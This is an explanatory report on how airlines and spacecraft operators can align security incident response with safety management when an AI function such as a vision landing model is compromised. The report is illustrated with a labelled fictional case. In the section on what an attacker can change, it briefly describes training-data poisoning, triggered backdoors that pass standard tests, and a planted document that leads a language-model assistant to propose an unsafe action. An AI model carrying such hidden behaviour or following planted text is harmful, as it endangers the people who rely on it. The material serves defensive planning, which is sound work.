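# Coordinating cybersecurity incident response with safety processes for AI in aircraft, spacecraft and other safety-critical systems

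## Why a security response to a compromised AI function is also a safety action

Incident response means finding an attack on computer systems, stopping it and repairing the damage. Safety management, in aviation and other hazardous industries, means working out what could hurt people and keeping that risk acceptably low. Organisations commonly give the two jobs to different people with different training, but the jobs overlap when an attacker reaches software that steers a vehicle or advises the people who steer it. The usual security remedy is to disconnect the affected machine, which on a moving vehicle also changes who or what is steering.

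An AI function is a task that a machine-learned model performs or advises on within a larger system, such as guiding an aircraft towards a runway or planning a spacecraft's manoeuvres. A compromise is an unauthorised change to, or influence over, the function's model, data, inputs, software or permissions. An attacker can therefore compromise the function without breaking into a computer, for example by painting a misleading pattern beside a runway to fool a camera.

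### Where AI functions fly

Airliners have long had certified automatic landing, but it normally relies on conventional control software and radio beams from an instrument landing system at the runway. Learned models that read camera images have landed aircraft in trials. In Airbus's ATTOL project, which ended in 2020, an A350-1000 test aircraft took off and landed by image recognition. The case below is fictional and does not report current practice. It assumes that an airline has approval to use such a function in daily service.

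Spacecraft are harder to sort into certified use, trials and plans. Kaczmarek (2025), in *AI cybersecurity*, finds no globally accepted technical standard for the safety or security of AI in space, so "certified" has no settled meaning there. It is more useful to separate what has flown from what companies plan. Phi-sat-1, a European Space Agency satellite, used AI on board to filter out cloud-covered images to save transmission capacity. Sierra Space has a more ambitious plan for AI to help its Dream Chaser spaceplane navigate to the International Space Station and dock there. For ground systems, Kaczmarek lists mission planning and the analysis of telemetry (the health data a satellite sends down) to predict which component will fail. The article is an overview by an author at a space company. It names few missions and gives no figures, so it is better evidence that these uses exist than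 of how common they are.

The consequences of compromising a function on this list range from lost pictures, for a cloud filter, to a possible collision between two spacecraft, for a docking controller.

### What an attacker can change

An attacker can target the model itself or something it depends on. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, August 2026) counts the whole stack behind a model as its supply chain, from data sources and labelling to cloud providers and update channels. (SoK stands for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of review article. This one comes from CSIRO, Australia's national research agency.) The table lists the main targets, with examples from aviation and space.

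| Target | What the attacker does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Model weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output | Alters the file or substitutes another | A landing model places the runway slightly to one side in low sun |
| Training data | Plants mislabelled or crafted samples before training | An Earth observation model reports objects that are not there |
| Live inputs | Manipulates what the sensors receive | False satellite navigation signals draw a spacecraft off its path |
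| Update chain | Breaks into the systems that build, sign or distribute releases | One altered release reaches every customer |
| Prompts and retrieved data | Plants text that a language-model assistant will read | A maintenance assistant recommends an unsafe procedure |
| Tool permissions | Widens or misuses what an AI agent may do | A planning assistant gains the right to send commands |

The last two rows concern assistants built on language models, and don't apply to a vision model for landing, which takes no prompts and calls no tools. They still matter to an airline or a mission control centre, because a person can act on an assistant's bad recommendation and so affect the vehicle. Thapa and colleagues give an example from an electricity grid. An attacker corrupts a document source that an assistant consults, and the assistant then proposes a switching action that is unsafe but looks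 procedurally normal. An operator under time pressure accepts it. No component on the grid has failed at that point, so a conventional alarm may have nothing to detect.

An attacker can train a model to misbehave only when a particular trigger appears, and such a model may pass every standard test if the test data lack the trigger. A digital signature doesn't help responders detect this, because it shows who released a file and that nobody has changed it since, not how the model behaves in operation. If the attacker controls the signing system, the signature is no longer good evidence of who released the file either.

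### The incident response cycle

The standard American guide to incident response is Special Publication 800-61 from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Its 2012 edition described the work as a loop with four phases: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and a review afterwards. Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues (2025) replaced that loop in the third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*, on the grounds that incidents used to be fairly rare and usually ended within a day or two, whereas recovery now often takes weeks or months.

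The new model has six Functions, borrowed from NIST's general Cybersecurity Framework. Govern, Identify and Protect cover preparation, which means setting policy, understanding the organisation's risks and putting safeguards in place. Detect, Respond and Recover cover the incident response itself. A category for improvement sits between these two groups. Teams can add lessons to it at any time and apply them to all six Functions without waiting for an incident to end.

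When something suspicious turns up, analysts generally compare it with preset criteria to decide whether to declare an incident. They don't need proof of damage, because the definition of an incident includes an occurrence that "imminently jeopardizes" the integrity of a system. The team then estimates severity and urgency. Nelson and colleagues suggest considering factors such as how critical the asset is, how its function and data are affected, how far the attack has got, who the attacker seems to be and how recoverable the damage is. The next step is containment, which stops a compromise from spreading or causing further harm before anyone has removed its cause. Eradication removes the cause, for example by deleting malware or closing the hole the attacker used. In recovery, the team checks its backups for tampering before using them, restores the systems, verifies them and monitors their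 performance.

Containment is the most important step here, and the guide tends to favour doing it quickly. It suggests that organisations consider letting security software act by itself, for instance by moving a compromised machine to an isolated network, and authorising outside providers to contain some attacks automatically. It also warns that deliberately delaying containment to watch an attacker can be dangerous, because the attacker may use the time to get into other systems.

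The guide does allow for side effects. It recommends that a policy state who may disconnect or shut down equipment, that human handlers be able to choose containment actions themselves, and that teams consider the disruption recovery work may cause. But its example roles include leadership, incident handlers, technology staff, legal, media, human resources, facilities and "asset owners". The list omits safety managers, maintenance engineers and flight dispatchers, and the example factors for setting priorities do not include injury to people. These omissions reflect the guide's scope more than a mistake, because Nelson and colleagues wrote for most organisations in any sector and expect users to adapt it. For an airline or a satellite operator, adding the missing roles is a large part of that adaptation.

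### Safety management, maintenance and operational control

The recitals in *Easy Access Rules for Information Security* (2024), published by the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), recall that EU law already required airlines, maintenance organisations and air traffic service providers to run a management system for safety risks. The guidance in the same volume defines a hazard as a condition or object with the potential to cause or contribute to an aircraft incident or accident, and a safety risk as the predicted likelihood and severity of a hazard's consequences. So when a model is suspect, the security analyst asks whether the file is genuine, while the safety manager asks what the aircraft would do if it were not, in which phase of flight, and what the crew could still use if the function were lost.

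Maintenance is part of continuing airworthiness, the work that keeps an aircraft in its approved and safe condition after it enters service. European rules divide this work between two kinds of organisation, which may belong to the same airline. A continuing airworthiness management organisation tracks each aircraft's condition and decides what work it needs, and a maintenance organisation does the work and releases the aircraft to fly. Software is part of an aircraft's configuration, so returning a model to an earlier approved version, known as rollback, is maintenance. Security staff may not expect this, because rollback is routine on an office server. On an aircraft, somebody with the right authority has to load a version that the approved design permits and record the change. An analyst who pushed an older file to the fleet could remove the attacker's code and still leave the aircraft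 in an unapproved condition.

Operational control is the authority to start, continue, divert or end a flight. An airline's ground operations centre and the captain share this authority, and mission control holds the corresponding authority over a spacecraft. These people know, for example, that an aircraft is twenty minutes from landing, how much fuel it has and what the weather is like at the alternative airport. Without that knowledge, a security team cannot tell how disconnecting a compromised AI function would affect the flight.

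Part-IS, a set of EU rules, ties these jobs to information security. It requires organisations to identify and manage information security risks that could affect aviation safety, and to detect, respond to and recover from such incidents. The rules come in two regulations because the European Commission's powers differ between fields of aviation. Delegated Regulation 2022/1645 has applied since 16 October 2025 to design and production organisations, aerodrome operators and apron management providers. Implementing Regulation 2023/203 has applied since 22 February 2026 (Papageorgiou, 2026, *Part-IS is now fully applicable*) to airlines, maintenance and continuing airworthiness organisations, air traffic service providers, several kinds of training organisation, and the authorities that oversee them, including EASA. EASA's *To which organisations does Part-IS apply?* lists the exemptions, which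 include organisations that deal only with certain light aircraft, and non-EU airlines. However, a non-EU airline's maintenance or training branch is covered if it holds an EASA certificate. The December 2025 revision of EASA's consolidated rules adds amendments on ground handling and on organisations that declare their activities instead of seeking approval. Although the rules now apply, they may not yet be in full operation. *Part-IS in 2026* (2026), by the consultancy Wavestone, mentions an 18-month development phase after the applicability date, which for airlines would last until August 2027. Part-IS also has a rule on response measures that themselves cause harm, and it sets deadlines for reporting.

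Part-IS is based on an idea that the guidance calls the functional chain. The safety effects of an attack appear mainly at the aircraft but usually originate upstream, at a supplier or service provider. Each organisation should therefore tell the next one down the chain what it knows about its risks, even though none can see the whole chain.

### What incident response for AI still lacks

Rules of this kind require an organisation to respond, but methods for responding when the suspect component is a learned model are less developed. Thapa and colleagues screened 250 publications on AI in critical infrastructure, kept 226, and judged that response playbooks specific to AI "remain nascent". Security teams often lack people who can recognise an attack on a model or interpret the model's outputs. Tools for listing the components and data that an AI system depends on are immature, so an operator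 may be unable to find out quickly where a suspect component is in use.

Another shortcoming is that frameworks set out principles of human oversight and robustness but often lack procedures for quarantining a model, switching to a fallback (the simpler controller, procedure or human control that takes over when an AI function is withdrawn) or rolling back a change while the service keeps running. When several frameworks apply, it can also be unclear who approves an update, who may order the fallback and who deals with the vendor. Thapa and colleagues want future procedures to recognize that models, prompts, retrieved sources and tool permissions can each be the subject of an incident, and to include playbooks for handling evidence, rolling back changes, handing over authority and operating in a degraded mode.

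Thapa and colleagues' most useful proposal for vehicles is to measure the time from the onset of unsafe behaviour to effective containment or a safe handover. This includes the minutes people spend validating the alert, escalating it, getting approval and confirming that the action worked. They argue that this is the operationally meaningful figure, although researchers usually grade a detector by its accuracy or running time. The corresponding figure in safety engineering is the time to hazard, which runs from the onset of wrong behaviour until the system can no longer be brought to a safe state. If containment takes longer than the time to hazard, it comes too late, however accurate the detector was.

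The review's findings should be applied to aircraft and similar systems with some caution, because it covers frontier AI, meaning large general-purpose models and the agents built on them. It explicitly distinguishes these from narrow systems such as a landing model, and it treats transport as one sector among several. Only 35 of its sources bear on the capacity to respond, and according to the review, such counts show what the literature covers, not how often anything goes wrong. Citing it as a survey of what airlines can do would be a mistake. Still, the gaps it describes in procedure and responsibility do not depend much on the type of model.

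### A fictional case

In a fictional case, a supplier tells an airline at 14:00 on a Monday that someone has broken into the server that digitally signs the supplier's model releases. Release 4.2 of a vision-based landing guidance model, which the autopilot follows near the ground, may be an altered file with a valid signature. The release is on 26 of the airline's 40 aircraft. Seventeen of these are on the ground and nine are airborne: one on final approach at 600 feet, two bound for an airport whose instrument landing system is out of service, and six others in cruise.

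In security terms this is a familiar event. A compromised vendor whose software then reaches its customers is one of the examples of an incident that Nelson and colleagues give. If release 4.2 were a program on office laptops, an analyst would isolate every laptop that had it and investigate afterwards, and the analyst would be right. Let *p* be the chance that the file is altered and does harm before anyone finds out, *C* the size of that harm, and *W* the expected harm from withdrawing the function. Isolating at once makes sense when

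*p* × *C* > *W*

For a laptop, *W* is an afternoon's lost work, so even a faint suspicion is enough to justify a response. Switching the laptop off also puts it in an obvious safe state, which is a condition a system can hold without unacceptable risk. For an aircraft in flight, *W* depends on where the aircraft is and may be as grave as *C*.

The aircraft at 600 feet, flying at 140 knots on the usual three-degree slope, descends about 740 feet a minute, so it is just under 50 seconds from the runway. The airline will not have finished reading the supplier's message by then. If somebody could disconnect the model remotely at that moment, the pilots would have to take over the landing without warning, perhaps in cloud, with little height left to deal with any problem. Leaving the model connected could be worse if the file has been altered. Nobody on the ground can make an informed decision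 in time, so whatever protects this flight has to be on board already.

The two aircraft heading for the airport without an instrument landing system have more time and fewer options. The landing model may be the best guidance available to them there. Withdrawing it could mean a less precise approach or a diversion to another airport, and whether either is acceptable depends on weather and fuel, which the security team does not have in front of it. For the six in cruise, withdrawal costs little for the moment, because the autopilot does not follow the model until the aircraft is near the ground. (This assumes that an altered release would confine its mischief to landing. Nobody knows that at 14:00.)

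The airline can't look up *p* or *W*. The supplier has said only that the file may have been altered. But the airline can lower *W* by giving people warning. A crew told during cruise that it will have to land without the model can brief for the landing, check the weather and choose another airport if necessary. Withdrawing the model at 600 feet would create an emergency. A short delay can therefore make containment safer, which is close to the opposite of the office rule.

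Waiting also carries risk. Each landing that relies on release 4.2 is another exposure to whatever the attacker may have put there, and Kaczmarek notes that a compromised autonomous system can act before anyone on the ground can intervene. The usual office response is nearly right for the 17 parked aircraft, which should stay where they are until somebody establishes whether they may fly with the function switched off. But if the supplier's warning goes first to the security operations centre, the team that monitors the airline's systems for attacks, the staff there can isolate a laptop without asking anyone but have no authority over any of the nine flights.

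## Settling who decides, and rehearsing it, before an incident

At 14:00 it is too late for the fictional airline to start working out who has authority over its nine flights in the air. An airline can settle most of this in advance by writing down who may order what, approving a few urgent actions and putting the supplier's duties in the contract. It can then rehearse the arrangement to test whether it works.

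In their general guidance, Nelson and colleagues recommend that decisions about incidents take other kinds of risk into account, including safety and AI risks. But they leave each organisation to decide who weighs the safety risk, and what the others should do if they can't reach that person.

### Separate teams and a shared list

Public transport agencies have a similar problem. *Transit Cybersecurity Framework Community Profile* (Tang, Alshtein and colleagues, 2026) gives voluntary guidance for American bus and rail operators. NIST developed it with the help of workshops whose participants ranged from New York's Metropolitan Transportation Authority to Prairie Hills Transit in South Dakota. The guidance covers information technology, such as office computers, and operational technology, meaning the computers that run physical equipment such as signals. In some agencies one office looks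 after both, but agencies that divide them need a way to pass an alert from one owner to the other.

Small agencies find this easier because the same few people do several jobs. But Tang and colleagues warn that combining roles can create a conflict of interest, and want agencies to document who has authority to make which decisions. An airline resembles a large agency but divides responsibility further. The software on its aircraft usually belongs to the people responsible for continuing airworthiness, not to the office technology team or flight operations. The comparison is limited because the transit guidance excludes automated driving, probably the closest equivalent on the ground to a landing model.

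In *Cybersecurity Considerations for Systems Safety and Security Professionals* (2026), the American Public Transportation Association (APTA), an industry body, describes a disagreement over whether a cyberattack belongs in the security team's threat assessment or the safety team's hazard analysis. A panel of practitioners from both sides concluded that it belongs in both, and that the list of critical elements links the two documents. For an airline, the equivalent would be a single list of AI functions, used by both teams, that gives each function's installed version on each aircraft, its fallback and the person responsible.

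APTA also suggests forming a standing committee of executives, engineers, operations managers and safety and security staff, and drawing up a RACI chart, which records who is responsible, accountable, consulted and informed for each task. The paper applies the chart to certifying new systems, where a consultation can take a week. In an incident, "consulted" is too vague, because it doesn't settle whether the analyst may go ahead if the safety manager doesn't answer the phone.

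EASA's *Part-IS proportional implementation* (2026) advises authorities on overseeing organisations with relatively simple structures and systems. Among other things, authorities should check whether the organisation links its safety, security and information security functions. A group that holds several approvals may also delegate its Part-IS work to one "common responsible person", in which case the authority checks whether that person has enough capacity and delegated power. This role covers information security but does not include operational control of a flight.

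### Who may order what

The table proposes who should decide what at the fictional airline, with a last row for a satellite or spacecraft operator. It is a starting point, because the law and the organisation's approved manuals take precedence. Under US rules, for instance, the pilot in command has final authority over operating the aircraft and shares responsibility with the airline's dispatcher for planning, delaying and releasing a flight. EU rules make the airline responsible for operational control, and the airline decides in its own procedures how much of that control a dispatcher exercises.

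The incident commander in the table directs the whole response. The design approval holder is the organisation, often the manufacturer, that holds the regulator's approval for the design of an aircraft, system or part.

| Role | May order alone | Needs another's consent | Can only advise on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Security operations centre | Isolating office machines; stopping the airline's servers from sending out model files | Cutting a link or server that a current flight uses: operations controller and safety manager | Whether a flight should use the model |
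| Incident commander | Declaring the incident, assigning tasks, calling in the supplier | Withdrawing the function across the fleet: safety manager and operations controller | How a crew flies the aircraft |
| Safety manager | A short hold on a security action that may endanger a flight | Accepting a risk above the agreed limit: accountable manager | Whether a particular flight continues |
| Pilot in command | Disconnecting the function, abandoning an approach, diverting in an emergency | A non-urgent change of route: air traffic control, with operations informed | What the rest of the fleet should do |
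| Dispatcher or operations controller | Holding a departure, warning crews | Releasing a flight under changed conditions: captain | What the crew does in the cockpit |
| Continuing airworthiness manager | Keeping an aircraft on the ground, ordering an inspection | Installing a version outside the approved design: design approval holder, and the regulator where necessary | Decisions in flight |
| Maintenance organisation | Refusing to release an aircraft, locking away suspect loading equipment | Loading, removing or disabling software: a work order and approved instructions | Whether the model behaves safely |
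| Design approval holder | Telling operators which versions the design permits | A design change beyond its own powers: regulator | Whether an airline stops flying |
| AI supplier | Stopping its own releases, revoking its signing keys | Supplying a replacement for use in flight: design approval holder, then the airline | Withdrawal from the fleet |
| Flight director | Stopping a command sequence, suspending an AI planner, putting the spacecraft in safe mode | A non-urgent action that affects another operator's vehicle, as in docking: that operator | Whether the attacker has left the ground network |

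The accountable manager is the executive who answers to the regulator for the airline. Safe mode is a minimal spacecraft configuration that protects power, temperature and communication while operators investigate.

The safety manager's entry is likely to cause the most argument. Safety managers normally advise, and letting one direct flights would add another person to a chain of command that already includes the captain and the operations controller. But they still need some power to stop a security team from doing harm, so they should be able to pause the team's action for perhaps ten minutes. The pause should expire automatically so that a manager who raises a concern and then can't be reached doesn't block the response.

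A rule that two people must agree also needs a provision for when they don't. The airline could warn crews in flight and leave the decision to them, while keeping aircraft that are on the ground from departing. The accountable manager would then settle the dispute. Regulators can override these arrangements, and EASA expects organisations to have a procedure for carrying out measures that an authority notifies them of as an immediate response to an incident.

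### Actions approved in advance

A pre-authorised action is one that the responsible people approve in advance, so that somebody else can take it during an incident without asking them again. For example, Tang and colleagues ask transit operators to document which actions anyone may take on a critical system without logging in, such as pressing an emergency stop. EASA describes a similar method for simple organisations, in which staff know a list of triggering events, such as a suspicious message or an unresponsive application, and a short playbook gives the standard response to each. Salfati and Pease's *Digital Forensics and Incident Response (DFIR) Framework for Operational Technology (OT)* organises the response around how far an event has escalated.

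An airline's playbook also needs a condition for where each aircraft is, because the right action depends on it. The fictional airline might write the following card for when a supplier warns that its signing system may be compromised.

- Trigger: the supplier's duty manager confirms the warning when the airline calls back on the number in the contract.
- On the ground: the security operations centre stops sending out model files, and the operations controller holds every parked aircraft that carries the suspect release.
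- In the air: the operations controller tells crews in cruise to plan a landing without the model. Nobody contacts a crew below 1,000 feet, and nobody disables the model remotely.
- Exceptions: if a destination has no other suitable landing aid, the controller and the captain decide together what that flight should do.
- Expiry: the card's authority ends after 60 minutes unless the incident commander and the safety manager renew it.

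The safety manager, the continuing airworthiness manager and the heads of flight operations and security should sign the card, because they would otherwise have to consent during the incident. The accountable manager signs to accept the remaining risk. The design approval holder should confirm in writing that the approved design allows crews to land with the model switched off, since an airline can't establish that by itself. Captains don't sign, because the card gives them information and doesn't change their authority.

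Besides the 60-minute limit, the card should lapse when its assumptions stop being true. A new model release, a change to the fallback or autopilot, or a drill in which the card fails should suspend it until the signatories have reviewed it, and it should expire after a year in any case. It should also lapse during an incident if the facts no longer match its assumptions. For example, if the attacker turns out to be inside the system that carries messages to the cockpit, crews can't rely on a warning sent through it.

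The card also gives attackers who know about it a reason to forge a message from the supplier, since one such message will keep 17 aircraft on the ground. The trigger therefore requires a return call to a number already in the contract, which takes a few minutes but makes it harder for a stranger to stop the airline's flights.

### Does asking for safety consent help the attacker?

Each consent required in the table can give an attacker more time, and an intruder with live access can reach other systems while two managers try to contact each other. Thapa and colleagues count approval time as part of the time to containment for this reason. Whether the wait is worthwhile depends on what the safety manager might prevent and how quickly the harm grows.

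Let *W* again be the expected harm from withdrawing the function. Let *q* be the chance that consulting the safety manager prevents a harmful withdrawal, *r* the expected harm that each minute of waiting adds, and *d* the length of the wait in minutes. If consultation avoids the whole of *W* when it succeeds, which is a simplification, it is worth the wait when

*q* × *W* > *r* × *d*

As an invented example, suppose that *W* is 100 units of harm and *q* is one in ten. Consultation is then worth a delay of up to 20 minutes if each minute adds half a unit of harm, but only one minute if each adds ten units. The example shows that the dispute is mostly about *r*, which differs greatly between compromises.

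An office laptop needs no consultation, because *W* is close to zero. If an altered landing file on an aircraft in cruise can do harm only during landing, *r* is almost zero until the approach begins, and the attacker gains little from a ten-minute wait. That condition is unproven, so the airline shouldn't use the whole cruise for discussion. An AI planner that can send commands to a spacecraft could have a high *r* and a high *W* at once, and the objection is strongest in that case.

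When both are high, it is better to obtain the safety manager's consent before the incident, through a pre-authorised action, than to act without it. Tang and colleagues give similar advice about equipment at remote sites with no permanent staff. Because people need time to get there, the operator may have to design the system so that it can limit the damage until they arrive, for instance by remote shutdown or disconnection. Tang and colleagues also want operators to recognise that such shutdowns affect operations and to communicate those effects during the response.

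The least reliable number in the calculation is *q*. If a safety manager has approved every proposed action in five years of drills, the manager may be adding little but delay, though the security team may also have learned to propose safer actions. An airline should record how often the consultation changes the decision, and what would have happened otherwise.

### What the supplier's contract has to cover

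The fictional airline learned of the problem because its supplier chose to tell it. But under point IS.I.OR.215(c) of Part-IS, an organisation must require its contractors to report information security events to it if those contractors may expose it to information security risks that could affect aviation safety. The contract sets out how they report. The airline's own duty to report to regulators is separate.

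Point IS.I.OR.235 applies only when an organisation contracts out information security management itself, for instance by hiring a company to run its security operations centre. EASA explains that the organisation remains accountable for compliance and must oversee the contractor, and that the contract must give the competent authority access to the contractor. Risks from operational contractors and suppliers come under the general duties to assess and treat risk in points 205 and 210. Those points would normally cover a company that only supplies a landing model. EASA accepts that a simple organisation may handle both kinds of contractor through similar processes, but an airline that copies its security contractor's terms into the model supplier's contract will probably miss what is specific to the model.

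*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) separates the work of the organisation using an AI system from that of its provider. The organisation may need to contain compromised integrations, disable affected applications or coordinate with the provider. The provider may need to revoke access to a hosted model, isolate the servers that run it, freeze training, retrain the model or return to a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) known to be safe. The paper also calls for frameworks to specify who hands over to whom and who has authority to take disruptive action.

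How much the airline depends on its supplier varies with where the model runs. If a maintenance assistant runs on the supplier's servers, only the supplier can shut it down, although the airline can block its own connection. Revoking access does not affect a landing model already stored on 26 aircraft, and revoking a signing key helps only if something on board checks the key again. For the landing model, the airline needs evidence from the supplier showing which releases the compromised server signed, what their correct fingerprints are (short codes computed from a file, which change if the file does) and which earlier version is trustworthy.

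The term "known-good" can be misleading. If an attacker planted samples in the training data a year ago, every checkpoint since then may contain the same hidden behaviour, and the approved design may no longer permit an earlier one. The contract should therefore require the supplier to state the evidence that a checkpoint is good, and to store both the checkpoint and the evidence separately from the systems that build and sign releases.

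Tang and colleagues list contract terms that also suit an airline, including deadlines for reporting incidents, audit rights, secure remote access and commitments on how long support lasts. They also recommend that operators identify AI components inside larger purchases. An airline may have bought the landing model as part of an avionics package and have no contract with the company that trained it. In that case, the avionics maker's contract has to pass the duties down to that company.

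For the fictional airline, the following terms would have helped on Monday afternoon:

- The supplier telephones the operations controller as well as the security operations centre within 30 minutes of suspecting a compromise, even if it cannot yet confirm one.
- A technical contact with access to the release records is available at any hour.
- The supplier does not disable or replace a function in use on an aircraft without the airline's agreement.
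- Remote access by the supplier's staff requires an open work order and ends when the work does.
- The supplier takes part in the airline's exercises.

The 30-minute limit is an example. A better limit would be the time to hazard minus the minutes the airline needs for its own part. Any deadline would be too long for a flight already on final approach.

Gekker and colleagues ranked response frameworks and playbooks third for cost-effectiveness among their priorities for AI security. The ranking is based on the judgment of more than 20 experts and leaders, not on trials of any playbook. Some authors disclose that they work for companies that sell AI security services. The paper's division of tasks between provider and user still seems reasonable, because it follows from who controls which systems.

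### ED-206 and its revision

Aviation has its own guidance on passing warnings between organisations. *Guidance on Security Event Management* (ED-206), published in June 2022 by the European aviation standards body EUROCAE, helps manufacturers, suppliers and operators develop procedures for identifying and reporting security events, and for starting a response that takes continuing airworthiness into account. It is modelled on safety reporting, which airlines have long experience with. EUROCAE's American counterpart, RTCA, issues the same guidance as DO-392.

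In the fictional case, ED-206 would be most useful after the supplier's message arrives and before the work order is issued. A security analyst records a possible breach of a signing server, but a continuing airworthiness manager needs to know which part number and software version are suspect, and on which aircraft. An event procedure that connects these two kinds of information is worth having before an incident. EUROCAE's description of ED-206 does not mention machine-learned models, so the airline would have to add details such as the training data version and the checkpoint.

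The document also predates the final European rules. EUROCAE published it on 23 June 2022; the first Part-IS regulation is dated three weeks later and the second four months later. A revision, ED-206A, is in draft, and EUROCAE's *WG-72 SG-3 Security* gives a target publication date of 31 March 2027. Until then an airline can use ED-206 for its procedures, but it should check them against Part-IS. The same working group's guidance on information security for continuing airworthiness, ED-204A, dates from October 2020.

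### Exercises

Exercises in aviation and space have mostly not tested who makes decisions during an incident. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, built its 2018 Cyber Europe exercise around attacks on civil aviation, mainly to rehearse cooperation between organisations. In 2023 the European Space Agency let a team from Thales attack its experimental satellite OPS-SAT to look for weaknesses, and the team took control of the environment that runs the satellite's applications. Neither exercise dealt with who may withdraw a landing model from an aircraft in flight.

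The general guidance is more helpful for designing such an exercise. Tang and colleagues recommend tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through a scenario, with the control centre, maintenance teams, technology staff and suppliers all present. They cite advice to drill response plans at least once a year and to include announced and unannounced tests. APTA lists a progression from walk-throughs and tabletops to drills and full-scale exercises. NIST's *Responding to and Recovering from a Cyber Attack* (2026), a draft guide for manufacturers, uses attack scenarios developed with industry. A factory scenario can help with the technical side of the attack, but it doesn't involve equipment that is in flight at the time.

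The fictional airline can use its own case as a two-hour tabletop exercise. At 14:00 the supplier's message arrives in the security operations centre's inbox. Participants get the flight positions only if they ask operational control for them. Ten minutes in, the facilitator announces that the safety manager is on a plane and out of reach. Later a second message, apparently from the supplier, says that the first was a false alarm. The participants should verify it by calling the number in the contract. If they don't, they have found a fault in the arrangement.

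Timing each step shows where the delay comes from. Suppose the first of the six cruising aircraft begins its approach at 14:25. In a first run without the card, an analyst opens the message at 14:06, reaches the safety manager's deputy at 14:13 and gets the operations controller's agreement at 14:17. The continuing airworthiness team produces the list of aircraft at 14:21, and the last crew acknowledges the warning at 14:27, which may be two minutes too late. Finding the deputy and agreeing on the action took 11 of the 27 minutes. Waiting for someone to open the message, producing the list and getting the crews' replies took the other 16.

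In a second run, the airline uses the card and keeps the list of aircraft up to date in the control centre. The analyst still opens the message at 14:06. The supplier confirms it by telephone at 14:09, the controller sends the warning at 14:12, and every crew has acknowledged it by 14:18, seven minutes before the first approach. A call from the supplier straight to the operations controller could also save most of the first six minutes.

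The airline could record these results each time:

| Measure | What a poor result may point to |
|---|---|
| Minutes until someone reads the supplier's warning | The warning goes to an inbox that nobody watches |
| Minutes until the team reaches the safety manager or a deputy | No duty rota, or outdated contact details |
| Minutes until operational control has a correct list of affected flights | Software records that don't match the aircraft |
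| Minutes until the last cruising crew acknowledges | A slow message system or an unclear instruction |
| Orders from people without the authority to give them | Staff don't know the table of powers |
| Minutes until the supplier identifies a trustworthy version, with evidence | A missing contract term or poor release records |

The airline should compare its slowest result with the shortest time available, because an average can hide a flight for which the response would be too slow. EASA advises simple organisations to choose a few relevant indicators, and warns that having very many can mean that measurement has become an end in itself. Counting drills carries the same risk. One unannounced call to the safety manager's deputy on a Sunday night would give the airline more useful information than ten exercises held on weekday mornings with every manager at a desk.

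## Building a fallback that can take over in time

The pre-authorised card can't help the aircraft at 600 feet, which needs a fallback on board that can take over fast enough. The other flights need a fallback too, though they have longer to arrange it. Withdrawing the AI function without one leaves nothing in control. On a spacecraft, the fallback may be safe mode.

### The Simplex architecture

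Control engineers faced a version of this problem before attackers were their main worry, because they wanted to use sophisticated controllers that nobody could prove safe. One answer is the Simplex architecture, which pairs such a controller with a simpler one. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to a 1998 paper by Seto and others, and the idea of "using simplicity to control complexity" to Lui Sha's 2001 work.

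Simplex has three parts. An unverified main controller normally runs the system. A simple, verified backup controller is ready to replace it. A decision module monitors the state of the system and hands control to the backup when that state gets too close to a limit. In the fictional case, the landing model is the main controller and the fallback is the backup controller.

The difficult part is choosing the limit at which the backup takes over. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) starts from the admissible states, which satisfy every safety constraint. But a system in an admissible state may already be unable to avoid breaking one. An aircraft descending steeply at 50 feet hasn't hit anything yet, though no pilot could stop the descent in time. Simplex must therefore switch while the system is still in a smaller set, the recoverable states, from which the backup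 can keep it safe from then on.

The decision module checks only at intervals, so designers add a margin to the switching limit equal to the distance the system could move between two checks. If the module checks every half second, an aircraft that can descend at up to 1,400 feet a minute could lose about 12 feet between checks. The module therefore has to switch at least 12 feet above the lowest height from which the aircraft can recover.

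For systems with roughly linear behaviour, engineers can calculate the recoverable states using an established method, which *Restart-Based Security Mechanisms for Safety-Critical Embedded Systems* (Abdi, Chen and colleagues, 2017) summarises. The vector *x* describes the state of the system, such as its position and speed, and *u* is the command to its motors. The state changes at the rate *Ax* + *Bu*, and the safety constraints have the form *Hx* ≤ *h*. An optimisation program finds a backup controller *u* = *Kx* and a matrix *P* such that *x*ᵀ*Px* keeps falling while the backup is in control, and every state with *x*ᵀ*Px* < 1 meets the safety constraints. All of these states are recoverable, because a system that starts in one of them stays within the safety limits under the backup's control.

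Engineers disagree about how much they have to prove about the backup beforehand. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes two schools. One requires extensive verification of the backup, the monitor and the switching logic. The other makes no assumption about the backup, because the computer checks each of the backup's plans during operation and can always return to the last plan that passed. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues take the second approach in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021). In a case study on groups of F-16 aircraft, they prove that neural network controllers avoid collisions even though the networks occasionally issue unsafe commands. For incident response, the choice of approach mainly affects what the security team has to protect. In the black-box design, an attacker gains a great deal by corrupting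 the checking program but little by corrupting the backup.

### Run-time assurance for aircraft

The aviation version of Simplex goes by the name of run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), also known as F3269-21, sets out an architecture for it, and ASTM, an American standards body, lists that edition as active. The standard applies the term "complex function" to any component that hasn't gone through accepted aviation design assurance, which includes machine-learned models. The other components have to be trustworthy, and they work in this order:

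1. An input manager checks incoming data, for example by rejecting a compass heading above 360 degrees or readings that contradict one another.
2. A safety monitor compares the behaviour of the complex function, or of the whole aircraft, with a trigger threshold. The threshold lies inside the outer bounds of safe operation.
3. If the behaviour crosses the threshold, the monitor selects a recovery function and a switch passes control to it. Exactly one source is in control at any time.
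4. The recovery function keeps the aircraft within the outer bounds and, if possible, brings it back inside the threshold. If the aircraft leaves the outer bounds, the arrangement has failed.

The protection works only where both a monitor and a recovery function do. In the standard's notation, *D*(RF) is the set of operating conditions that the recovery functions cover, *D*(M) is the set that the monitors cover, and the system as a whole covers

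*D*(RTA) = *D*(RF) ∩ *D*(M)

ASTM requires designers to ensure that nobody relies on the protection outside this overlap. The fictional airline's monitor might compare the model's estimate of the runway's position with the signal from the instrument landing system. At the airport where that system is out of service, the monitor has no signal to compare against, so the two aircraft heading there are outside *D*(M) even if their pilots can go around.

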